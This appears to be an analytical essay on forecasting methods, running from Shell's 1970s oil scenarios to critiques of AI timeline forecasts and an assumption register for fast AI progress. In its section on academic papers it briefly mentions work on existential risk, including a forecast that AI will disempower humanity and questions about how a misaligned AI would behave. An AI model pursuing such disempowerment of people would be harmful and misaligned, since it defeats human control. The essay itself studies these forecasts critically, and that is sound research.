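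The planners found their predetermined element in oil by combining trends that the company usually considered separately. American demand was rising while domestic oil and gas output had stopped growing, so imports would jump. Japan's demand for oil was growing about 20% a year. The planners also asked what each producing government would want. To meet the oil companies' expectations, Saudi Arabia would have had to pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, and would have earned more than it could usefully spend. Countries that badly needed the money, such as Indonesia, didn't have the reserves. The planners concluded that for some years a higher price would give the main exporters a reason to produce less oil, though most forecasters would have expected them to produce more.

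In September 1972 the team presented two families of scenarios. In the first, a supply disruption arrived in 1975. The second started from the managers' existing picture of the world, in which there would somehow be enough oil, and spelled out what that picture required. One of these became known as the "three-miracles" scenario:

- Explorers would have to make very large finds in every oil region at once.
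- Producing governments would have to deplete their reserves at whatever rate consumers wished.
- No war, accident or surge in demand could occur, because the system would have no spare capacity.

Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of yielding the necessary reserves. If the chances in three regions are independent, the probability of success in all of them is 0.3³, or 2.7%. Better drilling technology would help in every region at once, so the true probability would be somewhat higher, but still small. A manager who thought each discovery was plausible could see from this calculation that the plan as a whole was implausible.

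Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. He came to think that managers make decisions using a mental model of the world, which he called their microcosm, and that a scenario is useless unless it changes that model. In 1973 his team therefore made the disruption the expected case and added two "phantom" scenarios that delayed it by five and fifteen years, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon.

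They also warned the refining and marketing managers that oil demand, which had always grown faster than economic output, would now grow more slowly. The American forecasters of 1972 had assumed that a very similar relation, between economic output and total energy use, would stay fixed.

### Whether the scenarios prepared the company

The evidence that scenarios prepared Shell for the 1973 oil crisis is weaker than two accounts suggest. Shell (2013) opens a history of its scenarios by saying that the crisis shocked the global economy but not Shell, and Craig and colleagues also credit the scenarios with a readier response to the embargo.

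The embargo came in October 1973, about two years before the date in the 1972 scenarios. By Wack's account, most decision centres had not acted on those scenarios, and only the embargo convinced the remaining doubters of the 1973 scenarios. Turnbull (2022) notes in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* that other oil companies besides Shell also warned governments about shortages.

Historians disagree about how much the scenarios mattered. Andersson (2020), in *Ghost in a Shell*, complains of "hyperbole" and "mythologization" in the management literature. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, argues that scenarios gained legitimacy through the "thought leadership" industry, which relied on the charisma of scenario practitioners. Turnbull reports that Fosbrook doubts the scenarios changed Shell's operations. But Turnbull finds from Wack's papers that they influenced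 the company, and from British government archives that they affected how Edward Heath's government responded to the crisis.

Wack writes that Shell decentralised further and so adjusted faster, and the introduction to his article adds that Shell sold its excess oil in 1981, before prices collapsed, while competitors were stockpiling. Crediting the scenarios for this would require showing that similar companies did worse because they had no scenarios, and that comparison is missing. Wilkinson, a former Shell scenario planner, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, are sympathetic to the scenarios, yet they report that top managers largely ignored them in the 1980s and that the company nearly closed the operation at least three times.

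Vecchiato's case study of Shell in Russia suggests a more modest benefit. Shell's managers there responded well to changes that their scenarios had not foreseen, because the scenarios had made them think about gas, pipelines and a more interventionist government. This is a single success, chosen in hindsight, and the record supports at most the conclusion that scenarios helped some managers understand events more quickly.

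### Robust decision making

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by the RAND researchers Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, sets out another approach, called robust decision making. Analysts start with a plan, run a computer model over thousands of combinations of assumptions, and look for the combinations in which the plan fails. They then change the plan and try again, looking for one that does tolerably well in almost all the combinations, even if it is not the best plan in any of them. Analysts more usually decide which future is most likely and then look for the best plan for it.

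In the thirty-year example, suppose a power company trusts the economist's forecast and builds for 2.43 times today's demand. The plan fails if the company ends up with over 50% more capacity than it needs, which happens if demand grows to less than 1.62 times today's level. An analyst tests every combination of output growth from 1% to 4% a year and decline in energy per unit of output from 0% to 3% a year, both in steps of 0.1 percentage points. That makes 31 × 31 = 961 runs, and the plan fails in 663 of them.

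A list of 663 failures is too long for a manager to use, so the analyst looks for a short description of them, a step called scenario discovery. *Thinking inside the box* (Bryant and Lempert, 2010) describes a version in which an algorithm searches for ranges of a few inputs that contain many failures and few successes. In the power company's case, 548 of the 663 failures occur in runs where the ratio falls by at least 1% a year, and the plan fails in 84% of those runs. Runs where output grows by 3% a year or less contain 546 of the failures, so both assumptions are load-bearing to about the same degree.

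If the analyst had varied only growth and kept the ratio fixed, as the economist did, 7 of the 31 runs would have ended in failure, all with growth of 1.6% or less. The company would have watched economic growth and felt fairly safe.

The plan fails in 663 of the 961 combinations, or 69%, but that isn't its chance of failing. The share depends on the ranges the analyst chose, and nobody has said that the combinations are equally likely. Lempert and his colleagues designed the method for cases where people can't agree on probabilities. A manager eventually still has to judge whether the failures are likely enough to be worth paying to avoid.

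RAND researchers used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California. The agency's plan became expensive mainly when a much drier climate coincided with a larger cut than expected in imported water and less rain soaking into the local groundwater. A planner who checked these changes one at a time could have missed the danger.

The method needs a model that runs quickly and people skilled enough to run it thousands of times. It can catch assumptions that everybody takes for granted, as long as they are numbers in the model, because the computer varies even numbers that no expert doubts. It could have shown the IIASA energy team what Keepin later found with a calculator. It does not test the model's equations unless someone writes alternatives. Ascher also warns that models combining many trends can become too complex for their users to follow how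 the trends interact.

### Conditional trees

Many questions have no model to run, so the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees build a rough one from people's judgements. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Conditional Trees*, which considers whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave a probability of extinction by 2100, named earlier events that would change it substantially, and estimated the new probability if each event happened. The researchers then wrote 75 questions precise enough to resolve.

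They ranked the questions by value of information, which is how far learning the answer should move the forecast on average. Suppose a forecaster in 1972 thinks there is a 10% chance that the United States will use less than 125 exajoules in 2000. She considers two questions:

- Will energy use per unit of output fall by 5% by 1977? She gives this a 20% chance. If it happens she will raise her forecast to 30%, and if not she will lower it to 5%. On average her forecast moves by 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points.
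- Will there be a worldwide depression by 1977? She gives this a 1% chance. If it happens she will raise her forecast to 60%, and if not she will lower it to about 9.5%. On average her forecast moves by 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about 1 point.

News of a depression would change her mind more, but the first question is about eight times as informative.

McCaslin and colleagues asked eight superforecasters to judge 13 of the new questions and ten of the most popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the new questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. But the comparison favored the new questions, because people on those websites don't choose questions for what they would reveal about extinction. Even the best new question, on whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response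 is ineffectual, would remove only about 6% of a forecaster's uncertainty on average.

The scores measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds. Some forecasters made these judgements in under a minute, and nobody can check whether they will change their minds as they expect until the first questions are settled in 2030. The method also takes a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews and 75 carefully worded questions for a single topic.

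A more serious limit is that the researchers asked only for events that the interviewee thought at least 10% likely, sometimes given an earlier event in the tree. A forecaster in 1972 who gave a lasting fall in energy per unit of output a 2% chance would not have mentioned it.

### What scenarios do to people's forecasts

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later worked on the conditional trees study, tested scenarios on experts. He asked them about the future of Canada, where Quebec might secede, and of Japan. When they broke broad outcomes down into detailed scenarios and judged each one, their probabilities summed to well over one, though the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot total more than one. The effect was strongest among experts who were open to many points of view, even though they had forecast better than the rest in his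 other work. They could imagine how almost any outcome might happen, which made each one seem more likely.

Detail makes a story easier to believe but less likely to come true, since every added detail is one more thing that has to happen. Working through detailed scenarios can therefore lead an expert to give probabilities that total more than 100%, and rescaling them doesn't fully correct the error. Suppose an expert gives the status quo 70% and three kinds of upheaval 10% each. After working through scenarios, he still gives the status quo 70% but each upheaval 30%, for a total of 160%. Rescaling the total to 100% cuts the status quo to 44%. For Canada, which did not break up, that would have been a worse forecast than his original 70%.

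Paul Schoemaker, a management scholar who had worked with Shell's planning group, reported a more favourable effect in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). In his experiments, business students gave wider confidence ranges for uncertain quantities after working through scenarios. This ought to help, since people's ranges are usually too narrow.

His result and Tetlock's probably reflect the same effect. Scenarios make people take more futures seriously, which improves the forecasts of people fixed on a single future but worsens those of people who already had a balanced view. Wider ranges can also miss the right answer. If scenarios about growth had led the economist in the thirty-year example to widen her range by half, to about 1.45 to 3.60, it would still have missed the true figure of 1.32.

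Later experiments studied decisions more than forecasts. Phadnis, Caplice, Sheffi and Singh ran three field experiments with practitioners for *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (2015). Using several scenarios did not raise or lower the practitioners' confidence overall. They judged an investment more favourably after a scenario in which it proved useful and less favourably after one in which it didn't, and they came to prefer flexible options.

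In *Testing the scenario hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked people to choose a strategy for managing a fishery. Some saw the uncertainty presented as a set of scenarios and others as a probability forecast. The scenario group more often chose strategies that worked across the whole range of possibilities, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. This supports using scenarios to choose plans that hold up when a forecast is wrong, but it gives no reason to think that scenarios improve the forecasts themselves.

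Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey of 77 large companies that found that formal foresight work made firms better at noticing and responding to change. No one seems to have compared the long-range forecasts of similar teams that did and did not use one of these methods.

### Variables that nobody put in

All these methods can combine only what people put into them. Gordon says that any influence left out of the list of events is excluded from the study. If the power company's analyst leaves out the ratio, more runs will not reveal it. Craig and colleagues make the same point about scenarios, which they consider weak when their writers assume without much thought that the main driving forces will not change. The energy agency's solar modellers, for example, left the feedback between cost and sales out of every scenario.

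One partial remedy is to compare the trees of people who think differently. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a forum post, suggests looking at someone else's tree for a factor missing from one's own, since correcting a flawed model is easier than inventing one. A forecaster in 1976 who compared her tree with one drawn by Lovins would have found energy efficiency on his and perhaps not on hers. This works only if one of the people has thought of the missing factor.

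Planners at the research institute SRI published seven scenarios of the American future. Because they knew that unforeseeable events might upset all the plausible scenarios, they included one they considered implausible, in which a preacher in the American West persuades the country to live simply. Nobody could have planned for that particular preacher, but a planner could check whether a power company would survive if its customers suddenly wanted much less electricity, for whatever reason.

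## What AI scenarios take for granted

Forecasters of advanced AI differ widely in which factors they include and how they treat them. Some assign a number to every factor. Others write a story and either list its premises beside it or leave critics to find them.

### The number with the least research behind it

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. She estimated how much computation training an AI system that could transform the economy would take, and when a company could afford that much. Nobody had built such a system, so she took her estimates from biology, and people came to call the forecast "biological anchors". One anchor was the computation a human brain performs. The highest, 10⁴⁵ operations, covered all the animal brains in evolutionary history. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, had needed about 10²³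 operations to train, and her weighted estimate was about a trillion times higher. She expected falling chip prices, rising spending and better algorithms to close the gap in the 2050s.

Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast now looks about twenty years too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that she was close on spending and chip prices and wrong mainly about algorithms. She expected better algorithms to make each unit of computation about 30% more effective every year. The research group Epoch AI later estimated the gain at about 200% a year, a tripling.

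Cotra's main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She reduced the figure because she thought researchers could optimise a narrow task with a clear score more easily than something as broad as transforming the economy. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on nearly solved ones, so she had adjusted in the wrong direction.

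Epoch found that the computing power used for leading training runs was growing 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, covering twelve orders of magnitude would take roughly 18 years if algorithms improve by 30% a year, 15 years at 68% and 12 years at 200%. Cotra's own model was more elaborate and gave later dates. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's figures into a 2023 update of her model, and the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

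Cotra acknowledged that, of the model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". But Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that she had entered such variables as single values, without a range. As a result, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Readers also could not easily see how far a different estimate of algorithmic progress might move the date.

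*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this diagnosis and argues that Cotra was also seriously wrong about the hard part of the problem, which is estimating how much computation transformative AI requires. Nobody can settle that until somebody builds such a system.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extended the same two trends in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He assumed that computing power and algorithms would each contribute a 3.2-fold gain (half an order of magnitude) a year, close to Epoch's 3.6 and 3.0. He concluded that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. A reader who scored his eight main predictions two years later judged three on track, two open, two too early to grade and one wrong.

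Situational Awareness wrongly assumed that openly released models would fade, leaving American companies with a lasting lead. By mid-2026 Chinese open models were only three to six months behind, at a fraction of the price. This was the only one of the eight assumptions that was wrong, but it matters because Aschenbrenner's advice to lock down the laboratories depends on secrets staying secret. In his defence, the best models are still proprietary, and a lead of a few months is worth more when progress is speeding up.

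### Ten conditions multiplied together

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) broke the question into ten conditions. By transformative AGI they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Five conditions had to come true:

- Researchers find the necessary algorithms (60%).
- AI systems learn new tasks fast enough (40%).
- Running them costs less than $25 an hour (16%).
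- Cheap, capable robots exist (60%).
- Chip makers and power companies expand on a huge scale (46%).

Together these conditions have an estimated probability of about 1%. The other five conditions were that regulation, delays caused by AI itself, war, a pandemic and a depression would not derail progress, with an estimated combined probability of 38%. Multiplying the two figures gives a 0.4% chance that all the conditions are met.

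Critics objected that the conditions are correlated. A much better algorithm also makes AI cheaper to run, which gives investors a reason to build chip factories and power stations. If five conditions each have a 50% chance of coming true, the chance that all five do is about 3% if they are independent, but can be as high as 50% if they depend on one underlying cause.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that the factors were "massively correlated" but said they had allowed for this. Each probability was conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the 46% for chips and power was much higher than they would have given it alone. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, but people find it hard to imagine the world each one assumes. One critic noted that their estimate for a depression came from its historical frequency, although a world in which cheap AI is about to do nearly all work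 is unlikely to face the usual odds. The same critic pointed out that they included a step for war stopping AI but none for war speeding it up, as a conflict over Taiwan might.

Someone who thought each success made the next very likely might give the first five conditions 80% each and the other five 95% each. The answer would be 25%, about sixty times higher. Tetlock's experts overestimated the probability of outcomes after working through detailed scenarios, but a long list of necessary steps can lead people to underestimate it.

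The two also assumed that AI would not speed up its own development much. One of them argued that if AI did half the work at OpenAI, which he thought had about 400 employees, those 400 could do the work of 800, a gain he did not consider path-breaking. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast roughly matches that gain. The disagreement is about whether the speedup will grow beyond that.

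### Scenarios with their premises attached

A set of scenarios can vary an assumption to show what depends on it. *Advanced AI* (2025), by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, presents five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They differ in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or many control it. Each opens with a list of baseline assumptions and has two endings.

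Listing a scenario's assumptions makes it easy to check. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* includes a scenario called "Plateau", in which more computing power brings little further progress, AI agents struggle with long tasks, businesses take years to adopt AI and private funding dries up. Capabilities in it have levelled off by late 2026. Progress has instead sped up, so a policymaker can set "Plateau" aside, although businesses may still take years to adopt AI.

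The Centre for Future Generations also published its method. The team began with 25 factors and kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gives 512 combinations, which the team thinned out and grouped. Every factor has a definite threshold. For example, automated AI research counts as a yes if AI can speed up the whole research process at least threefold.

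The team dropped public backlash, a global recession and a disruption of Taiwan's chip supply, among others, from its list of nine factors. It classed these as "upstream" because they act through the nine. A backlash could halt the growth of training runs and also make a treaty more likely. Trouble over Taiwan could cause a recession, slow computing growth and intensify the race between the United States and China. Dropping these factors keeps the list tidy, but it removes common causes that would move several of the nine at once. The writers put some back by hand, and "Plateau" includes both a trade war and a looming recession.

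Scenarios in the same set often share a premise that none of them tests. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 differ over whether the United States keeps its lead in AI, but transformative AI has arrived by then in both. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) expects capabilities to keep rising even if progress slows significantly. They may be right, but a reader who assumes the scenarios cover all possible futures will overlook both premises.

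### How quickly people take up AI

Many fast AI scenarios assume that better models will quickly transform the economy. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this transformation will take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took a generation or more. On this view, a better model changes little until organisations, laws and habits adapt.

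Speaking to Lawfare about *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo said that AI becomes so important that "everything else just sort of gets steamrolled by it". Writers rarely state this background assumption so plainly. It lets them leave out elections, recessions and wars unrelated to AI.

Both could be partly right, because AI companies are among the fastest adopters of AI. Kokotajlo complains that they are automating their own jobs before everyone else's. Hospitals and law firms could take twenty years to reorganise while AI research speeds up within a few companies. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore weak evidence against a rapid speed-up in AI research, though it might reduce the revenue that pays for that research.

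Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that organisations will keep adapting at their historical pace. Working from home spread slowly for forty years, then tripled in the United States within two years when governments closed offices. A similar shock could speed up AI adoption, and a serious accident could set it back.

### A slowdown by agreement

In July 2026 the group behind *AI 2027* published a second scenario. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" (Axios, *First look*, 2026) that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced an *80,000 Hours Podcast* interview with Kokotajlo, report that the group gives anything like this scenario a 5% to 20% chance.

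Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) openly states the scenario's largest assumption. America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. This lets the scenario focus on whether China would sign an agreement and whether each side could check on the other.

Critics found assumptions in the part that the group had fixed. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a president cannot simply reorganise an industry, because private firms own the laboratories, Congress controls the money and courts protect property. A commenter on the announcement noticed that the government never considers taking over the AI companies, although it has legal powers that might allow this. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* complains that the plan has no procedure for making decisions under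 the agreement.

The group thinks inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous lead. The second estimate depends on the first and on how quickly algorithms improve. If algorithms kept tripling in efficiency every year, the hidden chips could do after about four years what all the chips together could do at the start. The agreement would slow research, so the real interval should be longer, but nobody can judge the group's estimate of more than a decade without a figure for algorithmic progress.

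The plan's timetable may already be out of date. It has the president facing the choice in 2028 or 2029, and the devices for monitoring data centres taking one to two years to develop. By November the same group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

### What academic papers leave out

All these forecasters at least discussed chips, money or governments. But Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found that academic papers on the dangers of AI mostly do not. They looked for tacit assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Almost none mentioned the material, economic or political conditions that such a future would require, and most treated AI as a free-standing agent whose abilities simply grow. Bareis and colleagues considered it significant that none started from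 constraints such as the contest over chips, financial bubbles or the concentration of AI infrastructure.

The finding is useful but covers only part of the literature. The three researchers searched two databases of indexed journals in September 2024, and they acknowledge that such databases don't cover every view in the field. Cotra and Aschenbrenner, who both estimated spending and computing power, published outside those journals, and the scenarios from 2025 and 2026 appeared after the search.

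Some papers also don't need these conditions. An engineer can explain how a type of dam would fail without forecasting whether anyone will build one, and a philosopher can ask how a misaligned AI would behave without forecasting the supply of chips. The criticism does apply to a paper that gives a date, such as one in the sample whose forecast is that AI will disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest.

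Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible trajectories. That goes further than their evidence, since a paper can omit electricity and still describe a plausible future. Sceptics also have background assumptions. David Thorstad, whose paper is one of the few that Bareis and colleagues praise for discussing constraints, pointed to the end of Moore's law and falling research productivity. Computing power for training nevertheless grew 3.6-fold a year, largely because companies spent more on chips.

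### Ten spoilers in a sidebar

A forecaster can list the right assumptions and still learn nothing from them. In July 1997 *Wired* magazine published "The Long Boom", in which the futurists Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden described twenty-five years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment. *Mapping Out the Next 20-Year Boom*, Knowledge at Wharton's review of their later book based on the article, puts growth in their scenario at 4% to 6% a year. At 5% a year, an economy becomes 2.7 times as large in twenty years. The American economy grew about 2% a year between 2000 and 2019, a rate that makes an economy 1.5 times as large in twenty years.

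A sidebar listed ten "scenario spoilers" that might cut the boom short. They included a new cold war between the United States and China, a Russia that becomes a kleptocracy and an uncontrollable plague. A review in the New Statesman (2022) calls the list "spookily accurate".

The list made almost no difference to the rest of the article. Karpf, in *The Curse of the Long Boom*, notes that Schwartz and Leyden did not estimate how likely the spoilers were or discuss how to prevent them. He compares the sidebar to mentioning, in the middle of 11,000 words about a picnic, that it might rain. Planners who followed Dewar's method would have prepared for the spoilers in case they happened.

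Leyden later accepted that all ten spoilers had appeared in some form, but wrote that "they still did not stop the overarching story". He had some grounds for this, since billions of people did come online and China did become rich. But he had never written down what would count as stopping the story, so he could always decide afterwards that nothing had. He has since published a new forecast of progress up to 2050, with another ten spoilers.

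### An assumption register

A register of assumptions is more useful than a list of spoilers if each entry has a current value and a signpost. The table gives both for each assumption in a typical scenario where AI progress stays fast until 2030, and shows which other assumptions each one affects.

| Assumption | Value in late 2026 | Signpost that it is failing | Also affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training keeps growing | 3.6-fold a year | The largest training run less than doubles in a year | Electricity, algorithms, research speed-up |
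| Investment keeps rising | Ahead of Aschenbrenner's 2024 projection | Large technology companies cut spending plans two quarters running | Computing power, electricity |
| Electricity supply keeps up | Record US building plans, but PJM is short for 2028–29 | Finished data centres stand idle without power | Computing power, public reaction |
| Algorithms keep improving | 3-fold a year | The gain falls below 1.5-fold a year | Research speed-up, regulation |
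| AI keeps speeding up AI research | About 1.7 to 2 times at Anthropic | Two estimates in a row show no increase | Algorithms, investment, regulation |
| Regulation does not limit training | No US–China limit, though the US restricts chip exports | A major country caps training runs | Computing power, investment, research speed-up |
| The public tolerates AI | Distrust of AI companies, but no general ban on training | More than 70% of people in the US, Europe and China want AI progress stopped | Regulation, investment |
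| War and trade disputes do not cut off supplies | Export controls, and the Hormuz crisis in energy | China blockades Taiwan | Computing power, investment, electricity, regulation |

The growth rates for computing power and algorithms come from Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025, so they may miss recent changes. The Centre for Future Generations chose the 70% threshold itself, and it is probably too high to give much warning, because legislators often act on much less. The value for war and trade is the hardest to keep current. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the rivalry between the United States and China over AI has widened from technology to their systems of government and economies.

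Some entries are also easier to measure than others. Companies publish their spending every quarter, but outsiders know about the research speed-up mainly from METR's partly redacted report, so the speed-up is less useful to governments as a signpost.

Four of the other seven entries affect computing power, and four affect regulation. A forecaster who changes one entry at a time will miss the combined effect when, say, a blockade of Taiwan cuts the supply of chips, frightens investors and pushes governments into a race.

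### When AI progress provokes regulation

Suppose a scenario needs 10,000 times more effective computation than developers have in late 2026. Effective computation is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, so at the register's rates it grows 3.6 × 3.0 = 10.8-fold a year. Developers would reach the required level in 3.9 years, with a hundredfold gain halfway through, after 1.9 years.

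If AI systems at the halfway point frighten the public and legislators respond by limiting the growth of training runs to 1.5-fold a year, the length of the second half depends on the other rows.

| What happens after the halfway point | Computing power per year | Algorithms per year | Time for the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | × 3.6 | × 3.0 | 1.9 years |
| Law, and algorithms improve as before | × 1.5 | × 3.0 | 3.1 years |
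| Law, and researchers have fewer chips for experiments | × 1.5 | × 2.0 | 4.2 years |
| No law, but AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress | × 3.6 | × 9.0 | 1.3 years |
| Law, and AI doubles that pace | × 1.5 | × 9.0 | 1.8 years |

The same law delays the scenario by more than two years in one case and by about five months in another. If AI is already doing much of the research, limiting computing power alone achieves little unless it leaves researchers short of chips for experiments.

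A law regulating AI is more likely if progress is fast. A forecaster who gives fast progress a 50% chance and a law a 40% chance, and treats them as independent, gets a 30% chance of fast progress without a law. But if the chance of a law is 60% when progress is fast and 20% when it is slow, the overall chance of a law is still 40%, while the chance of fast progress without one is only 20%. She should therefore raise her estimate for the law whenever her estimate of the research speed-up rises, even if legislators have done nothing yet.

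A law can also fail, and if it limits training runs but not chip manufacture, hardware keeps accumulating in the meantime. After three years of 3.6-fold annual growth, there would be 47 times as much hardware, while the largest permitted run would have grown only 3.4-fold. If legislators then repealed the law, developers could increase their largest run about fourteenfold almost at once. Kokotajlo raised the same danger in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox produced, and thought a broken agreement might leave the racers with ten or even a hundred times more computing power than before. His group therefore wants the data centres built during the slowdown to be destroyed if the agreement collapses, which would require a method that works after the two governments have stopped cooperating.
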